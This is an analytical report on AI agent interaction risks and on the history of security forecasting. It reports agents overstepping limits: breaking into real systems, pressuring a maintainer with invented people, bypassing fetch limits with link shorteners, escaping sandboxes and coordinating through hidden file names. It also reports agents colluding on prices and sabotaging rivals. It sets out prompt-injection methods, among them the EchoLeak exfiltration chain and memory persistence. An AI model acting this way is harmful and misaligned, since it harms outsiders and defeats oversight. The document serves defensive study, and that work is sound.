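In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half its flaws were in code the lone agents had not been told to search. When Anthropic counted only flaws in code that both had searched, the two methods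 seemed comparable. But the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a defender who had tested software with lone agents would have missed most of what a group could find.

The second experiment was a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. This confirmed economists' earlier prediction about pricing software and showed that closing a channel may do little to prevent collusion if the agents can see the results of each other's actions.

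In a test of how agents pool evidence, groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favored the worse option, and the facts that favored the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A company that evaluated a model by testing one well-informed agent would greatly overestimate how well a group of agents running on that model would choose.

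The last experiment was based on something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three agents had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Agents on every model soon treated the others as saboteurs and fought back. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs, sometimes disguised as harmless ones, that kept shutting down their rivals' work. In 120 trials per model, agents on Mythos 5 ended 98% of their conflicts in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force. Most conflicts between agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

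Anthropic also noticed that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited computing queue started programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A tester watching a single agent would have seen only a sensible name or a program that sent requests a little too often.

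These results support the claim that groups need their own tests. They are weaker evidence about behavior outside the laboratory, where agents will run on different models and have different backgrounds. Anthropic expects such agents' behavior to vary more. Because models differ so much, a company also can't assume that last year's result applies to this year's model. Even for the same model, good behavior in one test may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 was the main peacemaker in the programming conflict, but it also committed most of the misconduct in a British test that summer.

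### Letting a program search for failures

Twenty researchers can try only so many attacks, and they will tend to try the ones they think of first. Language models have a similar bias toward familiar combinations of tools. At Meta, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, tried to correct for this by combining experiments with an analysis of the system's design. Their program works in five steps:

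1. It lists what each tool needs before it can run, what the tool changes, and what harm could result. A tool for sharing files, for instance, needs an existing document and can expose it to the wrong person.
2. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. Creating a document makes it possible to share one.
3. It picks a harm and follows the arrows backward to find a chain of tools that could cause it.
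4. It turns the chain into a realistic situation with an innocent request from a user, and runs an agent on it.
5. If harm results, it swaps some of the tools for similar ones and tries again. If the agent gets stuck, it corrects its list of what the tool at that point needs and rebuilds the earlier steps.

Jung and colleagues ran the program on 30 simulated services with 914 tools, which make more than 400,000 pairs, not counting longer chains. They compared it with STAC, an earlier method in which a language model proposes the chains. Each method produced 250 situations for each of four models.

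| Model under test | Harmful outcomes, STAC | Harmful outcomes, X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.4% | 31.6% |

On average, the agents also used 41.5% of the tools at least once, compared with 13.9% under STAC. This improvement suggests that design analysis and experiment work better together than either does alone. The analysis finds chains that could be dangerous, and the experiment shows which of them an agent will follow.

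The program built every situation to make harm possible, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents cause harm in real use. More than half the tools still went unused. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the situations and simulated the services, so the services behaved as a language model would predict. An odd limitation like the one behind the screenshot leak might never have come up.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harm and which situations are worth building. Researchers at Anthropic make similar choices when they look for misbehavior with Petri, the company's testing tool. They imagine a situation in which a failure would matter, simulate it, and read the transcripts by hand. This can reveal unexpected behavior by the agent, but it is less likely to reveal risks that arise only in situations the researchers didn't think to simulate.

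### A test that reached real people

The strongest objection to this approach is that the tests themselves can harm people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

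In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute investigated and found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

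The institute had accepted the risk of internet access when models were less capable, but it didn't revisit that decision soon enough. It expected agents to use the internet for downloads, not to approach real people. It hadn't told them not to contact people because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

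Other researchers had described this kind of behavior beforehand. Will Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that "none of this was unanticipated" and points to earlier warnings by Hammond and colleagues and by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the Hammond warning, but he is right that both discussed agents colluding and causing harm as a group. The institute could not have learned from either one which test would go wrong.

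However, a fairly simple analysis of the institute's own setup might have predicted the failure. The institute had put an agent with hacking skills and no filters on the open internet and given it a very hard goal. Anyone who started from the losses to avoid, as in STPA, would have asked what stopped the agent from attacking outsiders. The sandbox protected the institute's systems from the agents, but not anyone else's. This somewhat undermines the experimental view, because the test was meant to reveal unforeseeable behavior and failed in a way that a diagram could have predicted.

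Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. The testers had set up the runs separately, but the agents connected them through a public website. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with accounts they could use, and later agents found and used them. Because the nine runs influenced one another, they are weaker evidence of a 21% rate than nine independent runs would be.

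### Other incidents in evaluations

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Fortune (2026), software that Claude published in one test was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In another test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after working out that the company wasn't part of the exercise. None of the victims had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

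Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If the first three incidents had been spread evenly over the 141,000 transcripts, a batch of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of containing one. But all four came from one partner's tests, so checking that partner's network settings would have been much more effective than reading transcripts at random.

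In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

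The link-shortening case is a small but clear example of interaction risk. A shortening service forwards visitors from one address to another, and this normal behaviour weakened a limit on the fetching tool. Anthropic had already foreseen the general tendency behind such cases. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that earlier reports on its models had described their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post admitted that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Evaluations were one of the places where the models were most likely to take such actions.

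### The trade-off between safety and realism

Testing AI systems without outside connections protects outsiders, but such tests may find no interaction risks, because those risks come from the connections. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default, and that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. A test without web access couldn't have revealed Claude's use of link shorteners unless somebody had thought to simulate one. The next such workaround may therefore first appear when customers use the model.

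Isolation can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic thinks the models in the July incidents may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet because they had been told that everything was simulated. A leaky sandbox can therefore be more dangerous than an openly connected test. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first instruction still applies if the sandbox fails.

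Sandboxes can fail even when testers configure them correctly. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Will Anderson, coordinated through a message board hidden in file names.

Testers can keep some of the realism. UK AISI is building network controls that allow only certain kinds of traffic, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic asks its partners to let a model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins, and to make sure the task can be solved. Blocking an action at the last moment loses little information about the agent, because the attempt already shows what it would have done, but it prevents testers from learning how others would have responded. The British incident showed that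 a human reviewer could spot the malicious code. Testers would not have learned this if the attempt had been blocked, but the reviewer had not agreed to take part.

Volunteers can supply some of that information. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers played the strangers and most of the victims, and the agents ran on isolated machines. Even so, one agent posted about its experiences on a public website for AI agents, and another agent outside the laboratory added the first agent to a list of offenders.

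Testers can safely recreate an incident after it has happened. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic recreated the scenarios from its partner's tests, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% in newer models. This comparison is more trustworthy than either figure alone because any lack of realism affects all the models tested, although the newer models might have learned about the incidents in training.

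Tests for failures that have not happened yet should be more isolated when their effects cannot be undone. A company can reasonably let an agent fetch public web pages under a monitor that stops it from sending anything. An agent that could publish software, email strangers or switch electrical equipment on or off should first be tested on copies of those systems, even crude ones, and its testers should treat a test that finds no failures as weak evidence about the real systems.

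## Whether AI creates new kinds of interaction risk

If AI mostly repeats old interaction risks in new places, security engineers can use existing catalogs of those risks and decades of past cases. They can check a new system against the catalogs and use incident rates from older systems to make forecasts. If AI creates new kinds of risk, the same catalogs and rates will mislead them, because a team that has checked every listed risk will think it has finished even though the new risks aren't on the list.

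A risk can also be partly new, as when engineers recognize a failure at once but find that the usual remedy doesn't work. So it helps to ask separately whether an older catalog of risks would have led someone to look for the failure, and whether the known remedy would have stopped it.

### The confused deputy

In the 1970s, a company called Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers, lost some of its billing records. The culprit was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), explains what happened:

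1. Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to record which features of the programming language people used. They gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, where the record would go.
2. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. The billing records were in the compiler's directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for the debugging output.
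4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the records.

This made the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the permission.

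Hardy's remedy was the "capability", a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output has to give the compiler a capability for the file that will receive it. A user with no right to change the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't direct the output there.

An AI email assistant can fail in much the same way. In an example from Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a message tells the assistant to forward its owner's three most interesting recent emails to the attacker, and then to delete them along with the message itself. The attacker can't open the mailbox, but the assistant can. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the condition exactly. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when

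(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

In the example there, an employee who cannot access the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can access the database, and it answers.

Hardy's remedy works well in the salary case, because the agent can act with the employee's permissions. It is harder to apply to the email assistant, because the assistant's model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text. The compiler, by contrast, received the file name in a slot meant for the user's choice, so its programmers knew whose authority should apply to it.

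### Commands and speech on one line

Telephone engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. In the 1960s, American telephone switches took commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls, and a plastic whistle from Cap'n Crunch cereal boxes could produce that tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but that stopped only particular tricks. The lasting solution was Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that sent commands on a separate channel, where callers' tones had no effect.

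CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, treats language models as the latest case of an old problem, in which a system treats data as commands. This history supports the view that AI interaction risk continues older risks, because someone who knew it could have predicted that a system receiving commands and strangers' text in one stream would obey forged commands. The history is less help in finding a remedy. Schneier on Security argues that nobody can yet separate commands from other text in a language model, because people want the text it reads to affect what it does.

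### Old weaknesses in new agents

OpenClaw, the free agent software used in *Agents of Chaos*, is popular enough to have a long record of security complaints. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) compared 342 reports from Reddit and GitHub with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software flaws. They found 521 instances of 59 listed types. About 35% concerned access control, such as control panels left open to the internet, 18% exposed data, and 17% malicious or badly checked input.

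This is weaker evidence for continuity than it looks, because some of the types are very broad. "Improper input validation" covers almost any case in which a system trusts text it shouldn't. A developer can validate a postal code by checking its length and characters, but no such check works for an email in plain English. Akhond and colleagues also needed six further mechanisms to explain why ordinary weaknesses do more harm in agents. For example, one user reported that an agent had kept retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the concerns users and developers reported were exploitable flaws.

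Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, make a more detailed case that these risks resemble older security problems. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, its tools to the services an operating system offers, and the agent's wrapper to the operating system's core, which decides what each user may do. In all four agents they studied, trusted and untrusted data shared one context. Operating systems dealt with a similar problem long ago by giving each program its own memory. An agent could run each tool in a fresh context that holds only the data that tool needs. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques can reduce many of the weaknesses, but that some of what agents do remains "insecure by design".

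*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers with decades of experience in computer security, similarly argues that engineers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security around it. One difficulty is applying the old rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. A spelling checker has a fixed job, so an engineer can see that it doesn't need to send email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model has no fixed job. Its job changes with every request, so someone has to work out the right permissions each time.

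### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The case for novelty is clearest when one compares prompt injection with an older attack that it resembles. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command:

find the customer whose name is '…'

In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a field meant for a name. A quotation mark ends the name early, "or 1 = 1" adds a condition that is always true, and a final symbol makes the database ignore the rest of the line. The database then returns every customer's record instead of one.

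Parameterized queries gave databases a reliable defense. The site sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the post, David C warns developers that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. He explains that a database treats commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

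He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do when it is confused. One such limit lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that has just opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

Knowing an old case can mislead a developer. One who remembers SQL injection will recognize the danger, but may then look for a filter or coding practice that removes it, and rely on that fix when connecting the agent to sensitive systems. Even when remedies exist, they can take years to be widely adopted. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after which a decade of breaches led to better practices.

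### How well the defenses work

Models have become much harder to fool. By mid-2025, attacks that researchers had written in advance no longer worked on the leading models. But attackers who adapted their text to each defense got past twelve published defenses, raising the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks from this kind of competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

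Prompt injection remains a problem even for models trained to resist it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which teams of AI agents wrote hidden instructions, observed how the target model reacted, and shared notes on what worked. An attack succeeded if the target made a particular tool call that was harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one of the 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make an agent that was booking a tutor record someone's vital signs. The swarm could reliably cause such calls, even in models that had seemed robust, and more capable attackers did better.

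Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate filters that normally protect Gemini, and a model might well be less likely to follow a harmful instruction than a pointless one, so their results don't show how often real attacks would succeed. But a harmless goal is the right test of whether a model separates instructions from data, because the model can't pass just by detecting that an action is dangerous.

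Defenses outside the model have held up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of adapted attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. A filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Those attackers addressed the model directly, so the result may not carry over to instructions hidden in an email.

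The old advice to enforce security outside the untrusted part of a system still seems sound. The new problem is that the untrusted part, the model, may stay vulnerable indefinitely, so an attacker who fools it can still use whatever permissions it needs for its job.

### Harm without an attacker, and agents that adapt

Security catalogs usually describe what an attacker can exploit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public reports of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses. In 81 of them, a generative AI system acted and somebody suffered real harm, and 34 of those 81 involved no attacker. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions not to make any. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known test of agents, involve an attacker. The registry's proportions depend on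 what people choose to disclose, so they can't show how common such accidents are, but anyone who looks only for attackers will miss some of the harm.

Harm without an attacker is new to many security catalogs but familiar in safety engineering. No attacker was involved when rental cars stranded a ferry or when software shut off a lander's engines. A team that used STPA alongside a threat model would be able to include the deleted database in its list of risks.

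Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, also report that all 451 incidents within the scope of OWASP's ten classes of agent risk fit at least one class. This is weaker evidence for continuity than it sounds, because OWASP published the classes in December 2025, after many of the incidents, and wrote them specifically for agents. One class, "rogue agents", includes any agent that behaves harmfully outside its intended function, which is so broad that it fits almost anything and doesn't tell an analyst what to check.

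Adaptation is harder to find in the older catalogs. A conventional program that has no way to upload an image stops with an error, but the agents in the screenshot leak found another way, which other agents then reused. An analyst therefore has to consider every route that an agent's permissions allow, including routes nobody designed. Agents have also coordinated without being told to, as when Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another's prices by reading public listings.

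These behaviors predate AI, though. Employees work around awkward rules, and rival firms can keep prices high without meeting. Catalogs of fraud and misconduct may therefore predict agents' behavior better than catalogs of software flaws, and some of the remedies, such as requiring two people to approve a payment, are centuries old. But two copies of one model may be much more alike than two employees, so both could approve the same bad payment for the same reason. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that agents fundamentally change the threat model for earlier AI systems, but acknowledges relatively few documented incidents in real operations.

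### Sorting the eleven cases

The eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos* provide a small test of both positions. Shapira and colleagues matched their findings to five of the ten classes in OWASP's list for language model applications, but OWASP wrote that list with such models in mind. This report's own sorting, below, therefore uses only ideas that engineers had before language models. "Known" means an older class accounts for the failure and suggests a remedy. "Partly" means an older class helps but leaves an important part of the agent's behavior unexplained.

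| Case | Closest older class | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent resets its owner's mail program to protect a stranger's secret | Missing permission check | Partly: the agent improvised a destructive substitute for deleting one email |
| 2. Agents run commands and hand over emails for strangers | Missing permission check | Known: only the owner should have this access |
| 3. An agent forwards an email with private details it had refused to reveal | Missing permission check | Known: a stranger should have no access to the mailbox |
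| 4. Agents fall into endless loops | Uncontrolled use of resources | Partly: a time limit ends a loop, but the agents also started their own project |
| 5. Ten large emails overwhelm a mail server | Denial of service | Known: limits on storage and message size |
| 6. A model provider's service cuts off answers on sensitive political topics | Dependence on a supplier | Known: test the supplier and have an alternative |
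| 7. A researcher uses guilt to extract growing concessions | Manipulation of staff | Partly: familiar in people, but not a software flaw |
| 8. A stranger poses as the owner by copying a display name | Spoofing | Known: check the account's permanent number |
| 9. One agent teaches another to download research papers | None | No harm to classify |
| 10. An attacker edits a rulebook that an agent consults | Instructions from an untrusted source | Partly: the agent also shared the rulebook unprompted |
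| 11. A false owner has an agent send accusations to its contacts | Spoofing | Known: the same check as in case 8 |

Six of the ten harmful cases are known, four are partly known, and none is entirely new. Case 8 is a particularly close match to a weakness Robert Morris described in 1985, in which Berkeley machines trusted a source address that the sender could falsify. When the stranger changed names in a channel the agent already knew, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory files.

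Case 10 includes a risk that the older classes leave out. The attacker persuaded an agent to keep a link to a "constitution" that the attacker could edit, and then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, the agent was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down, and it did. This part of the attack relied on a mistake engineers have long known to avoid, which is loading instructions from a file that outsiders can change. But the agent also sent the link to a second agent, although nothing in the document or the conversation called for this. The attack began to spread because the agent was being helpful, and not because someone had programmed it to spread, as with a computer virus.

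Case 4 was odder. An agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. A limit on running time would have contained the episode, but probably no older catalog would have led anyone to expect it.

Other people could reasonably sort the cases differently. For example, manipulating staff is an old security problem, so someone could move case 7 to "known". The sample is also biased toward known kinds of risk, because researchers tend to try attacks they have heard of, and these agents had so few restrictions that basic attacks worked.

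### What would settle the matter

A better test would set the list of classes before the incidents happen. The list could combine the Common Weakness Enumeration, OWASP's classes except "rogue agents", and the standard hazards of safety engineering. Several people would then independently sort the next 100 serious incidents into these classes. An incident that the classes only partly explain would count as outside the list if the unexplained behavior caused the harm.

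If fewer than 10 of the 100 fell outside the list, the continuity view would be right for most practical purposes, and companies could rely mainly on catalogs and past cases. If more than a third did, the novelty view would be right, and companies should put more effort into experiments and limiting damage. Anything in between would mean that the catalogs are useful but companies should also look for risks outside them. These thresholds are a matter of judgment, but 100 incidents would be enough to tell them apart. If the incidents were a fair sample, a result of 10 would suggest a true share of roughly 6 to 17%, and 33 would suggest 25 to 43%.

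By the same rule, cases 1 and 7 would fall outside the older classes, because the harm came from the agent's improvisation in one and its response to guilt in the other. Two cases in ten is in the undecided range. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could be from about 6% to 51%.

The test should also weigh incidents by the damage they do. If only five in 100 incidents fell outside the list but caused half of the losses, a company that relied on the list would be unprepared for some of the most damaging ones.

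## How accurate past forecasts have been

Even if AI creates some new kinds of interaction risk, people might still anticipate them. The best guide to whether they can is how accurate earlier forecasts were, including forecasts about computer networks made long before AI agents existed.

### What counts as a success

A forecast deserves credit only if it is clear what it predicted, how long before the event it appeared, and what then happened. A prediction that hackers will reach a car's brakes through its cellular connection earns more credit if it comes true than a prediction that hackers will attack cars, because the specific prediction could more easily have been wrong.

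Outcomes can be a misleading measure of a forecast's accuracy. Researchers can make their own prediction come true by building the attack, so a demonstration is weaker confirmation than a crime. A warning can also look like a false alarm because people heeded it and prevented the harm, so it matters whether anyone acted on it.

Hindsight bias makes the accuracy of past forecasts harder to judge. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments he published in 1975. In the first, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%, although the question asked only what the account made likely. False information also raised estimates. Readers who were told that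 the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among readers who weren't told the result.

In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew a result to answer as if they didn't know it, or as strangers who didn't know it would. They still overestimated how much anyone could have foreseen. Because trying to ignore the outcome is not enough, the scores below give credit only for what forecasters wrote at the time.

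### Worms that spread in minutes

In August 2002, Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver published a paper on how fast a worm could take over the Internet. They started from Code Red, a worm that had infected about 359,000 machines in less than a day in July 2001. Let *a* be the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* the number of vulnerable machines that each infected one can find per hour at the start. Then

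d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*)

The worm spreads faster as more machines look for victims, and slows down as it runs out of machines to infect. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

*a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

where *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half the machines. Code Red's early growth fitted a *K* of about 1.8 per hour, which means that the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 23 minutes.

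Staniford and his colleagues then worked out how an attacker could make a worm spread faster. A worm that started with a list of vulnerable machines and divided the search for more efficiently might infect most of its targets in 15 minutes. A "flash worm" with a complete list might need only tens of seconds.

Slammer appeared on January 25, 2003, five months later. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. That corresponds to a *K* of about 290 per hour, some 160 times Code Red's. At that rate, the equation predicts that the worm would spread from one machine to 90% of the total in under three minutes. Slammer slowed after about a minute because its own traffic filled the available bandwidth, but it still passed 90% within ten minutes.

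The forecast was right about the speed but not about the method. Slammer had no list of targets and tried addresses at random. It was fast because it fitted into a single small packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. The model also couldn't have shown where the damage would occur. Slammer put thousands of Bank of America's cash machines out of service and disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was already shut down. It reached the plant through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall.

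Better forecasting wouldn't have helped much, since Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw six months earlier and many administrators hadn't installed it.

### Cars and connected devices

In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at two American universities plugged a laptop into a car's diagnostic port and found that they could disable the brakes and stop the engine. The next year, Stephen Checkoway led members of the same team in taking over a car without touching it, through its Bluetooth and cellular connections, among other routes. This answered a possible objection to the first study, that someone already inside a car can simply cut the brake lines.

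This was a specific warning about an interaction risk. The phone link and the brakes each worked as intended, but the car's internal network connected them. In July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a similar path to take control of a Jeep while a reporter for *Wired* drove it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days, but the industry had been slow to respond to the warning four years earlier. The academic team had privately told the manufacturer of its test car. *Wired* later identified the company as General Motors and reported that it took about five years to protect the affected cars fully. The forecasters were right about what was possible, but the 2015 attack was another demonstration by researchers, and criminals have shown much less interest in crashing cars than the publicity suggested.

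Criminals did carry out the next predicted attack, which was to hijack devices that still had their factory passwords. In 2010, Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University scanned large parts of the Internet and found more than 540,000 such routers, cameras and similar devices. In 2012, an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 devices this way and used them to map the Internet. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, appeared in 2016. It initially tried about 60 common username and password combinations, and at its peak it controlled some 600,000 devices. That October, its attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

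The forecast came six years ahead and was accurate about the kind of failure, the devices and, partly by luck, their number. The remedy was cheap, but as with many warnings about the early Internet, the people who could act had little reason to, because a camera's owner hardly notices when it is used to attack someone else. Laws against shared factory passwords followed in California in 2020 and in Britain in 2024.

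### Forecasts that failed

The security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. In 2012, the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property and kill people. Hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused at least $10 billion in damage, but nothing in the decade after Panetta's speech resembled what he described. His defenders could say that heavy spending on defense prevented such an attack, or that it is still to come. Neither man gave a date or a threshold for what would count, so nobody can prove them wrong, and the attacks that did happen are little evidence that they forecast well.

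A more careful forecast also failed. In 2009, Pu Wang, Marta González and colleagues modeled the spread of viruses between mobile phones, using records of where millions of people went and whom they called. They concluded that phones had escaped a major outbreak only because no single operating system had a large enough market share, and that viruses would become a serious threat once one did. Android soon far exceeded that share. Malicious apps flourished, but no general epidemic followed in the next decade. Phone makers had begun to run each app in isolation and to distribute most apps through official stores. The model may well have been right about the phones of 2009, but the connections between phones changed before any operating system reached the required share.

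### The prompt injection forecasts of 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The paper introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and listed what attackers might do with it. The list is a good test of forecasting because it is long and fairly specific, and its date is known. They tried some of the attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and others only on mock applications they had built. They didn't measure how often the attacks worked.

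One prediction was data theft, in which an assistant would read an email containing instructions, look up private data and send it out. The researchers also pointed out that an assistant could leak data without permission to send messages, because fetching a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. They could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, because they had no access to it.

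In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack of this kind on that very product and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request. Microsoft had a filter for hidden instructions, but the wording gets past it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and follows its instructions.
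3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data. Another filter normally removes outside links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The chat window tries to load the image automatically. It may load images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and will fetch any address. The data reaches the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

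Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Its filters show that it had anticipated this kind of failure, but it missed the path through a Teams feature that was working as designed.

In 2023, only months after the forecast, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used images in Bing Chat to demonstrate a leak similar to EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral therefore seem to overstate the case when they describe prompt injection as largely theoretical before EchoLeak.

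Greshake and colleagues also predicted persistence, in which an injected instruction survives in an assistant's memory, and remote control, in which the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker. They could show these only on mock applications. In September 2024, Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it send him the user's later conversations. The editable "constitution" in *Agents of Chaos* combined persistence and remote control. Both predictions came true in real software, though researchers again carried out the attacks.

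### Prompts that copy themselves

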